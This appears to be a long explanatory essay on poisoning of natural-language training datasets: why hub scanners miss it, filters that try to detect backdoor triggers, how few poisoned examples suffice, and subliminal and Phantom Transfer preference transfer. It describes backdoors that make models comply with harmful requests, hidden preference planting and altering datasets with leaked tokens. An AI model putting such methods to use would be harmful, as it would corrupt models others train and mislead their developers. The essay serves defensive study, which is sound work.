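Suppose someone uploads a dataset repository containing two files. One is the EICAR test file, a short, harmless text used to check whether antivirus software works. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that scanners treat it like a file with a real virus. The other file is a table of questions and answers from Draganov and colleagues' United Kingdom dataset.

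mcpotato uploaded a test file of this kind to a real dataset repository, *43-eicar-street*, and the hub marks it "Unsafe". In a sister repository, *44-eicar-street*, the hub marks the README "Safe" and shows a notice that the repository has one unsafe file. We can deduce the result for the table from what each scanner looks for.

| File | ClamAV | Pickle scan | Secret scan | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
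| Antivirus test file | Flags it | Does not apply | Finds no key | None |
| Table with poisoned rows | Finds no malware | Does not apply | Finds no key | Gives a model trained on it a preference |

The outside scanners would not change this. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists the formats its scanner covers, and all of them are for models or saved objects, not tables of text. When VirusTotal (2025) announced its work with the hub, it named data poisoning as one of the risks, but the new tools it described explain what code does or look for unsafe file formats.

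The hub would therefore warn users about the harmless file and mark the poisoned one "Safe". Hugging Face advises owners to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". Anyone who then downloaded the repository would get the poisoned table with no warning.

The badge means only that a scanner checked that version of the file and recognized no malware in it. For a model file, that covers much of what a user worries about, since the immediate danger is that loading the file will run an attacker's code. For a table of text, it covers very little, because the danger comes from training on the table, and none of the scanners estimates what training would do.

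### Why the hub can find passwords in text but not poison

Text can be scanned even in very large volumes. TruffleHog's makers searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, about 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports that they found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The scan finished without errors on about 670,000 of the roughly 815,000 repositories, so the true number may be higher.

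Credentials suit this kind of search because an access key usually has a recognizable form, and the scanner can check with the service that issued the key whether it still works. This check removes most false alarms without anyone reading the files. No outside service can similarly confirm that a correct temperature conversion is poison. A hub could still filter text for suspicious content, but it would need another way to confirm each flag.

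The search also revealed a way for poison to get in. Ayrey's team found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, 237 of which allowed the holder to change files. An attacker with one of these could alter a trusted organization's dataset without first building a reputation. The poisoned rows might then be hard to remove, because people routinely build new datasets by copying and filtering old ones, and deleting the original would leave the copies in place. Leaked credentials had already spread this way. Some 44% of the working ones appeared in more than one dataset, and one key appeared in 1,131.

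### Has anyone found a poisoned dataset on a hub?

No dataset hub is publicly known to check natural-language training data for poison. Hugging Face's security documentation lists five scanning services: malware scanning, pickle scanning, secrets scanning, and scans by Protect AI and JFrog. Its file pages also show results from VirusTotal. None of these services checks content for poison. Other hubs may run such a check without publicizing it.

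There is also no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly placing a poisoned natural-language dataset on a hub. The nine malicious datasets that Zhao and colleagues found contained malicious code, as did the one that started the July 2026 intrusion. Draganov and colleagues released four poisoned text datasets with their research, but labeled each one as poisoned and described its intended effect. They reasoned that the attack was so simple that restricting access to the files would protect nobody.

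The closest thing to a case of secret poisoning is described in a blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* (2026). Its author claims to have uploaded 1,050 programming examples in October 2025, including 50 that taught models to write insecure code when a certain comment appeared. By the author's count, the dataset had 2,400 downloads before April 2026, when Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of the author reporting it.

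Nobody has independently confirmed this account. The dataset is gone, and the picture of its page is an AI-generated mockup. The post's author also claims that Hugging Face's library runs a dataset's own code by default, but version 4.0 ended that three months before the supposed upload. Even if the story is true, the examples were code, and the author thought a human reviewer would spot the problem in 30 seconds. The author does not know whether anyone trained a model on them.

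The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that datasets containing poisoned prose are rare. Researchers have found thousands of malicious packages in registries because they search every day and can prove that a package is malicious. Nobody is known to search dataset hubs for poisoned prose on that scale.

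## Can a backdoor trigger be found by searching the text?

In a dataset that plants a backdoor, the closest counterpart to a malware signature is the trigger, because it usually has to appear in many training examples before a model learns to react to it. Programs can find some triggers by searching the text, but their success depends largely on whether the trigger stands out from the surrounding text or is something that honest writers also use.

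### Strings, subjects and sentence forms

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the main kinds of trigger. Some attacks on language models use rare words, inserted sentences or altered characters, while stealthier ones use a writing style, a sentence structure or a logical condition. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers made of particular tokens (words and word fragments) from triggers based on meaning. In one attack it describes, the trigger is any question about a chosen subject, such as a political figure, and the model learns to answer them negatively. The figure's name may occur in most of the poisoned examples, but it will also occur in clean examples about politics.

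A pattern rule, such as a malware analyst might write in YARA, works well when the trigger is an odd string, because it matches that string and almost nothing else. If the trigger is an ordinary word, the rule also matches every harmless use of that word. Das and colleagues describe another backdoor that responds only when several chosen words all appear, in different parts of a prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million possible pairs, and many harmless pairs also recur. A rule for a sentence structure would have to analyze grammar, and it would still match harmless text with the same structure.

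Even when a trigger is an odd string, someone has to know the string before writing a rule to find it. Malware analysts learn what to look for from earlier attacks, and this knowledge stays useful because code has a fixed meaning. Python's eval function does the same thing in every program that calls it, so a rule about eval that an analyst wrote for one attack may catch the next.

A phrase's effect depends on what a model has learned to associate with it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used the same three Latin-looking words as a trigger in two experiments. The words made one model switch from English to German and another comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. They would do nothing to a model without that training, and similar-looking phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoors. A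 list of triggers from past attacks would therefore be little help in searching the next dataset.

Researchers have instead built filters that look for statistical traces of poisoning without knowing the trigger in advance. Each kind relies on a different assumption about how poisoned examples differ from the rest of the file.

### Counting words

The simplest trace is a word that occurs suspiciously often with one kind of answer. Suppose a dataset labels film reviews as favorable or unfavorable. A program can count how often each word appears under each label. Most words appear under both, but a trigger word appears mainly under the label the attacker wants. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* proposes a defense that uses such counts from the fine-tuning data to identify trigger words.

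An older filter, BKI, combines counting with a trained model. It finds words that strongly influence the model's decisions and recur across many examples, then removes every example containing them before the developer trains a new model.

These methods assume that the trigger is a recurring word and that its link with a label is abnormal. An invented string that appears in 250 examples, always with the same label, fits both assumptions. But many ordinary words also appear mostly with one label. "Dull" mostly occurs in unfavorable reviews because people use it to complain. When the trigger is a politician's name, a curator can't tell from word counts whether the negative answers about that politician come from an attacker or from the people who wrote the data. The methods are also harder to apply to open-ended instruction data, because a story or a piece of advice has no label to count words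 against.

### Looking for improbable text

A different kind of filter measures how well each word fits its sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use perplexity, a number that is low when a language model rates a passage as likely and high when it rates the passage as unlikely. The filter first calculates the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀. It then removes one word at a time and calculates the perplexity of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

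fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity of the sentence without that word. If removing a word makes the sentence much more likely, the word probably didn't belong there, and the filter deletes it.

Qi and colleagues designed the filter to clean prompts just before a model processes them, but note that it can also clean training data. They tested it on film reviews with rare words as triggers. It removed about 76% of the trigger words, and about 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. When it removed the trigger, the backdoor worked 18% of the time instead of 100%. The model's accuracy on normal reviews dropped by less than one percentage point.

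The filter also caught moderately common words when the attacker inserted them at random, because they were out of place. For one model, these words had activated the backdoor almost every time, and the filter reduced this to about 33%. When the attacker inserted a complete sentence instead, the filter only reduced the success rate from 100% to about 76%. It was less effective here because deleting one word from a grammatical sentence rarely makes the sentence more fluent.

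This approach fails when the trigger is fluent. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) found that ONION had limited effect when the trigger was a sentence structure, because ONION removes abnormal words and sentences with these triggers contain none. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023) found ONION ineffective against triggers written as natural-language instructions.

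It can also flag too much clean text. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied ONION to training data with the threshold set at zero. ONION found every example with a rare-word trigger but also flagged between 58.7% and 85.4% of the clean examples. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but probably miss more triggers. Qi and colleagues found that most of the normal words their filter deleted by mistake were rare, and real text is full of misspellings, unusual names and technical terms. A strict filter would therefore remove more from a chemistry dataset than from a collection of casual conversations.

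### Comparing the answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a filter that examines the answers and ignores the trigger. An attacker who wants a model to produce a particular message has to put that message in the training answers. If the wording hardly varies, the poisoned answers resemble one another more than clean answers do.

The filter works in two stages. In the first, a small reference model, trained separately for the same task, writes an answer to each prompt. The filter splits the dataset's answer into sentences and checks how many two-word sequences each sentence shares with the reference answer. If any sentence shares very few, the filter marks the example as suspect. This stage alone flags many good examples, because the reference model is weak and often words things differently.

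In the second stage, the program turns each suspect answer into a list of numbers using TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. It then groups suspects with similar wording into clusters. Clean answers cover many topics, so they form a loose cluster, while poisoned answers that share a message form tight ones. The program keeps the loosest cluster and discards the rest.

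Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on two Chinese-English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the examples, using rare words, combinations of common words, and sentence structures as triggers. The filter caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples in the main translation tests and 95.9% to 98.2% in the question-answering tests, and it flagged no clean examples in either. The backdoors worked in about 80% to 99% of attempts without the filter and in none after filtering.

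This is a strong result, especially for sentence structures, which a search for unlikely words misses. The filter also used less than a fifth of ONION's computing power and still worked when the reference model had a different backdoor. It was less dependable when poison was scarce. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poison, it caught only 65.4% of the examples with rare-word triggers, though it caught almost all of those with the other two kinds. It also flagged between 0.04% and 9.42% of the examples in clean datasets, because it treats every cluster except the loosest as poison, and clean data also contains groups of similar answers.

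The main assumption is that poisoned answers share some wording. They did in these tests, because each attack added stock messages to otherwise normal answers. Answers that all favor one politician but are worded differently might not form a tight cluster, and examples that are each correct and harmless may contain no unwanted message.

The first stage has a related limit. In translation, a large difference from the reference is informative because a sentence usually has a narrow range of good translations. It is less informative for a request such as writing a story, which has many good answers, most of which share little wording with any particular reference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers remain difficult to judge and that this limits where the filter can be used.

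### Looking inside the model

The text of a poisoned example may look normal even though a model trained on it processes it abnormally. For each input, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. Several filters search these representations for outliers. To use such a filter, the developer must first train a model on the suspect data, then remove the outliers and train again.

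*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a model can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels an honest unfavorable review negative because of the complaints in it, and a poisoned review negative because of the trigger. The method runs every training example through the model and records the numbers in the last layer before the output. It then groups the examples by label, compresses the numbers, and splits each group into two clusters.

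The split happens even when the data is clean, so the method needs another test to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. One test compares the clusters' sizes, since clean groups tend to split fairly evenly, while poisoned examples form a small cluster of their own. A more reliable test trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to label the examples left out. If it labels most of them differently from the dataset, they are probably poisoned.

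Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. They added an odd string to favorable reviews, labeled them unfavorable, and made them 10% of the unfavorable group. The method found all the poisoned reviews without a false alarm. It also gave a human reviewer something to check, because a summary of the most typical words in the smaller cluster included the trigger, along with "good" and "fun", which are strange words for bad reviews. This comes close to a good malware scanner, which points a reviewer to the suspicious lines.

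Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers without splitting the data into clusters. For each label, the method calculates the average representation and subtracts it from the representation of every example. It then finds v, the direction in which the remaining numbers vary most. Each example gets the outlier score

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the example's representation and R̄ is the average. A group of poisoned examples that differ from the rest in the same way can itself create the direction of greatest variation, and its members then receive the highest scores.

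In image tests, 250 poisoned pictures in a group of about 5,000 made a model misclassify more than 90% of pictures with the trigger. Removing the highest-scoring pictures and retraining brought the error rate to within 1% of a clean model's. The user has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label, including labels with no poison.

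Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which this separation works:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the share of examples that are poisoned. The condition becomes harder to meet as poison becomes rarer. The two averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of examples are poisoned, and about 35σ apart when 250 of 52,000 are (0.48%). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

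Both methods also need a real difference between the representations of poisoned and clean examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned pictures without a visible trigger and found that spectral signatures detected none of them in most tests, even when the affected label was known in advance. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a subtle pattern can leave poisoned and clean examples too close together to separate. Language models pose a further problem because their instruction data often has no labels for grouping examples.

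Newer detectors relax some of these requirements. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares each input with a small set of trusted examples, using both the representations and how they change from layer to layer. The detector checks prompts when someone uses the model, not training files, and it was tested on models trained on data with 20% poison. With the threshold set to aim for 5% false alarms, it missed 6.34% of the inputs with triggers and flagged 5.90% of the clean ones, on average. On one set of film reviews, however, it missed between about 10% and 44% of sentence-structure triggers, depending on the model.

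In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier training-data filters for depending on class labels and, in most cases, on trusted clean data or a known rate of poisoning. Their method, Telltale, tracks the model's error on each example during training. A backdoor is a separate task for the model to learn, so the error changes differently on poisoned examples than on clean ones. The difference is hard to see directly, but becomes clearer when the program breaks each error curve into fast and slow fluctuations. In tests on images, audio and text, Telltale found at least 95.52% of poisoned examples and flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones.

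A detector that examines a model's internal signals can still miss a backdoor if it looks for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. A Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Simple classifiers that read the language from the model's middle and later layers still indicated English after the trigger appeared, so a defense that searched those layers for signs of French would miss the backdoor. Other internal signs may exist, and the researchers did trace how the trigger worked, but they knew beforehand what it was and what it did.

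### How little poison is enough

The effect of scarcity on these filters matters more because of an October 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption, attacking one would require an impractical amount of poison.

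The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

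In these main experiments, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they describe their work as covering a narrow subset of backdoors. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code. In the researchers' own tests, later fine-tuning removed the pretraining backdoors, though some earlier studies found backdoors that survived fine-tuning.

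Smaller experiments suggest that the pattern extends to fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Draganov and colleagues, however, found that the proportion of poison mattered when the aim was to instill a preference, such as fondness for the United Kingdom. The rule for backdoors with a distinct trigger may therefore not apply to poison that shifts a model's opinions in general.

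Recent models can still learn backdoors from poisoned data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) poisoned Alpaca, a well-known set of instruction data, and found that models trained on it, including Qwen3, learned backdoors.

The Souly study measured how much poison a model needs but did not measure how much gets past a filter. Its gibberish documents contained hundreds of random tokens in a row, and a search for improbable text would probably find them easily. But if a fixed number of examples is enough, poison becomes a smaller share of the data as datasets grow, which makes it harder to catch with filters that depend on a visible cluster. The same false positive rate also discards more clean text as datasets grow. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so a filter that wrongly removed 5% of the clean text would discard about 13 billion tokens to find roughly 420,000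 poisoned ones.

Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A developer who keeps a copy of a dataset can test it again whenever a better filter appears.

### Cleaning a file of 52,000 examples

If a dataset of 52,000 examples, about the size of Alpaca, contained 250 poisoned ones, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would remove 225 of the poisoned examples and about 2,588 of the 51,750 clean ones. Only 8% of the removed examples would be poisoned, and 25 poisoned examples would remain in the dataset.

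These results would be terrible for a package registry. Reviewing every alert at a minute each would take about 47 hours, and the developers of more than 2,500 harmless packages would have reason to complain. But a dataset curator can delete every flagged example without reading any. The dataset shrinks by about 5%, no program stops working, and there are no appeals to handle. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues' filter wrongly removed 4.74% of a clean translation dataset, the resulting model's quality score changed by only 0.12 points, from about 52.

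Deleting examples does more harm if they have something in common. A filter that mainly removes rare words may strip out much of a dataset's medical vocabulary or most of its examples in a regional dialect, and the model will then be worse at handling medical text or that dialect.

PyPI's administrators could tolerate some missed malware because many malicious packages had almost no real users, but a developer who trains on the cleaned file trains on all 25 remaining poisoned examples, and their effects add up in one model. Twenty-five may be too few to create a backdoor, since 100 documents failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. But they also cite *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, which found that 100 examples were enough in fine-tuning, and neither number sets a safe limit for other models or behaviors. The same filter would have left 250 poisoned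 examples if the file had contained 2,500, although that many would probably be easier to detect as a cluster.

The next table applies published error rates to the same imaginary file. The studies used different tasks, and the tests of answer clustering and ONION used at least twice the file's share of poison, so the figures show only the scale of the trade-off.

| Filter and result used | True positive rate | False positive rate | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples removed |
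|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter | 90% | 5% | 25 | 2,588 |
| ONION at a zero threshold, fewest false alarms | 100% | 58.7% | 0 | 30,377 |
| Answer clustering, lowest main result | 95.9% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Answer clustering, weakest small test | 65.4% | 0% | 86 | 0 |
| Telltale, reported limits | 95.52% | 0.61% | 11 | 316 |

A single true positive rate can also hide large differences between triggers. With BERT, an older language model, Hu and colleagues' detector caught every rare-word trigger in the film reviews but missed 44% of the sentence-structure triggers. At those rates, filtering a file with 250 poisoned examples would leave none if the trigger were a rare word and about 110 if it were a sentence structure. A curator who does not know what kind of trigger the attacker used cannot tell which figure applies.

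## Why can examples that are each correct and harmless still poison a model?

A text filter can only catch poison that contains something out of place, such as an improbable word or a repeated message. Clean-label poison may contain neither, and because its examples are correct, a reviewer who checks them one at a time can reasonably approve them all. Clean-label poisoning comes from image recognition and predates today's language models.

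### Pictures with the right labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named clean-label attacks in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Earlier attackers mostly relied on wrong labels, which a person checking the data could correct. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not control the labels. In their scenario, the attacker leaves a picture on the web, a program collects it, and an honest expert labels it correctly.

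The attack works because an image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers and assigns a label based on those numbers. Two pictures that look entirely different to a person can produce nearly the same numbers. In one experiment, the poison was a picture of a dog with changes too small for a person to notice, and its numbers were close to those of one particular picture of a fish. An expert would correctly label the poison "dog", but a network retrained on it learns to label pictures with similar numbers "dog" too, including the fish.

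Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times with different target pictures, each time adding one poisoned picture to 1,800 clean ones. Every attempt succeeded. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2% on average, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. But the conditions favored the attacker, who knew the network's weights. The developer also retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures. When the researchers retrained every layer of a different network, they needed 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Later work relaxed these conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) demonstrated attacks on networks the attacker had not seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated them on networks trained from scratch.

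Text can't be changed invisibly the way a picture can, because a reader can see every word. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore calls a label clean if a person would have given the same one. It notes that many attackers make their changes less noticeable by replacing words with synonyms or rewriting sentences. The definition suits tasks such as sorting reviews. For an open-ended prompt, the closest equivalent to a clean label is an answer that a careful reader would accept.

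### A pattern that no single example contains

The choice among acceptable answers can affect how a model behaves on other subjects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which earlier researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird. Each answer was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. All the answers were real birds and harmless, but the trained model adopted a 19th-century persona on other subjects as well. A reviewer who saw one of these names might think it quaint, but would need to see many together to notice that they all came from the same period.

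Other patterns can be much fainter. Suppose most writers use a certain ordinary word in one of every 200 answers, while writers with a particular preference use it in one of every 100. Finding the word in one answer is very weak evidence of the preference, and 99% of these writers' answers don't contain it. But if the word appeared in 100 of 10,000 answers instead of the expected 50, the count would be about seven standard deviations too high, far too much to be chance.

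A person would struggle to use this evidence even with a program to count the words, because they would need a clean file for comparison, and any two writers use many words at different rates for innocent reasons. But training picks up such regularities automatically, because weight adjustments in conflicting directions mostly cancel out, while those in a common direction add up.

### Subliminal learning

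In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that data can pass on a trait without having any recognizable connection to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recounts how they told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Number sequences from a teacher with broadly harmful behavior also passed on that behavior, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

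The effect at first seemed to require the teacher and student to start from the same model. According to Draganov and colleagues, it almost vanished when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the proposed explanation, which depends on shared starting weights. A teacher fine-tuned from the student's starting model differs from it only by the changes fine-tuning made, including those that produced the trait. A training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's therefore tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

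According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on a few positions in the text, where teacher models with different traits would have produced different words or numbers. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect. But finding them requires access to such teachers, which someone who downloads a finished dataset usually doesn't have. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists other studies that search for the subliminal part of an otherwise harmless dataset.

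In October 2026, Tang and colleagues found that a teacher and student do not strictly need a shared starting point for a preference to pass between them. They fine-tuned small open models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal. A student passed their test if it preferred that animal more strongly than every comparison student trained by teachers without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the two Pythia models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a different family of models, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These pass rates are well above chance, but transfer was usually much weaker without a shared starting point.

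In the same study, Tang and colleagues tested how simple the pattern can be. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, independently of the prompt and the preceding numbers. The new sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In earlier studies of instruction-tuned models, similar changes had removed most of the effect. So in some models, the frequency of certain numbers can transmit much of a preference for an animal, even though no individual sequence contains an error.

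### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Prose is harder to study than number sequences because its meaning may give the trait away. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, published in March 2026, addressed this by fixing the meaning in advance. GPT-4.1 nano was both teacher and student. A teacher that loved a certain animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify things. An LLM judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of a sample of those that passed. The researchers then fine-tuned one student on 10,000 of the paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

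When the teacher preferred dolphins, the first student chose them 19.1 percentage points more often than the second did. For eagles, the gap was 11.1 points. The effect was weak for the other three animals. The gap was less than three points for both elephants and wolves, and the 3.6-point gap for owls could have been due to chance.

In the next test, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted the animals they loved. The students still picked up the preference, which rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mention of the animals does not explain this, because the same insults had no significant effect when a neutral teacher paraphrased them. Anyone who judged this file by its content would have expected it to make the students like the animals less.

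The researchers also searched for words that might have revealed the preference for dolphins. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, but every use fit its sentence. They did not have people check the paraphrases, so they may have missed small shifts in meaning. The teacher and student were the same model, so the study does not show that such paraphrases could affect a different one.

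### Phantom Transfer

People who download a dataset often train a different model from the one that wrote it. Draganov and colleagues tested this situation with ordinary instruction data in Phantom Transfer (February 2026). Two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote short answers to the 52,000 prompts in the Alpaca dataset. Each resulting dataset favored the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin. All of them also had a plausible legitimate purpose, making a model's answers more concise.

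The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The poisoning worked for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, while students trained on clean data almost never named the target. The clearest exception was GPT-4.1 as a pro-Stalin teacher, perhaps because its training made it less likely to adopt that persona.

The strength of the effect was hard to predict. Qwen3-14B picked up the preference for Reagan far more strongly than Gemma 4 12B did, but the order was reversed for Catholicism, which Qwen named in 12% of answers and Gemma in 38%. A scanner therefore could not give a dataset a single danger rating that applies to every model. In a separate test with 30 public figures, larger Gemma models were more susceptible than smaller ones.

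Open-ended prompts passed on the preference more effectively. In a test with Catholicism, training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts made Gemma-3 name the religion more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones. A story gives the teacher many more choices than a sum does. Draganov and colleagues also produced answers by directly altering the teacher's internal activations. These answers often praised the target outright, but they usually affected students less than the subtle ones did, which the researchers call confusing.

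### Eleven defenses

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses on these datasets. One removed 10% of the examples at random, as a baseline. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, two used an LLM judge, and one had a different model paraphrase every answer. Four, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, looked for outliers among numerical representations of the examples. The last was a classifier trained on known poison.

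The word-frequency filter and the judge each had a basic version and an "oracle" version with information that real defenders would lack. The oracle judge had a description of the target, the method and the model that wrote the data. The oracle word filter compared the dataset with a clean version of it.

These filters worked well on older kinds of poison. On a dataset with an odd trigger word, the basic word filter and the basic judge both found 100% of the poisoned examples. The oracle judge found all the poison in two other datasets, one of facts about Adolf Hitler that make a model adopt his persona and one that uses Israeli dishes. The oracle word filter caught everything in the Hitler dataset but nothing in the one about dishes. In two further datasets, the answers concealed a code. An oracle judge given a description of the code found all 1,035 poisoned examples in each and flagged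 no clean ones.

On the Phantom Transfer datasets, every filter in this group flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The table shows the percentage flagged in the datasets generated by Gemma-3.

| Target | Word frequency, basic | Word frequency, oracle | LLM judge, basic | LLM judge, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
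| Joseph Stalin | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The basic word filter also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it barely distinguished poison from ordinary text. It flagged many examples for features such as code formatting. Some of the oracle judge's removals were better justified. For example, it removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. But removing such answers did not eliminate the preference. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers after this filtering and in 50% after random removal, a difference of three answers out of 50.

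Paraphrasing reduced the preference more than the oracle judge did. Averaged over the four targets and the two OpenAI students, the model named the target in 58% of answers after random removal, 51% after the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, so Draganov and colleagues understate the best cases when they call these reductions marginal. However, the same model named the United Kingdom in 52% of answers after paraphrasing, up from 36%, so a defender could not count on paraphrasing a suspect file to remove the preference.

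The classifier had an even greater advantage because it learned from poisoned examples for all four targets. It sorted examples into five classes, the four targets and clean, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Single examples therefore contained some evidence of the poison, but not much. Filtering with this classifier stopped GPT-4.1 Mini from naming Stalin, but the model still named the other targets in 34% to 56% of answers. After the four outlier filters, it named the targets in 30% to 82% of answers.

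### Questioning the trained model

Since filtering the data failed, Draganov and colleagues also examined the trained models. Direct questions about each model's favorite thing, its loyalties and what it should avoid mentioning exposed the preference for Reagan. They put the same questions to backdoored models, which favored Catholicism mainly when a prompt referred to Reagan. The table shows how often the judging model noticed a problem.

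| Model questioned | Plain preference | Backdoored version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 without poison | 30% | 10% |

The difference is not surprising, since none of the questions mentioned Reagan, the cue a backdoored model would react to. Gemma-3 is an exception that the study does not explain.

Even when the judge detected something, it often could not identify what it was. For the plain preference, it mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1 and 30% of those for Gemma-3, but never for the other two models. For the backdoored models, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. A developer would know only that something might be wrong with the model.

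Two other audits were less reliable. One forced a model to continue a sentence about its loyalties or favorite things. On the plain version, this raised suspicion in 100% of cases for OLMo-2 and 60% for Gemma-3, but also 40% for the unpoisoned model. The other used Petri, an automated auditing program in which one model questions another. With its default settings, Petri gave the four poisoned models scores of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean one 6.4.

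### The conditions behind these results

The main Phantom Transfer datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. This made the attack stronger, because its effect depended on the poisoned share. It also put the outlier filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, at a severe disadvantage, because they look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and a fully poisoned file has none. Their failure here is therefore poor evidence about how they would perform if 5% of a file were poisoned.

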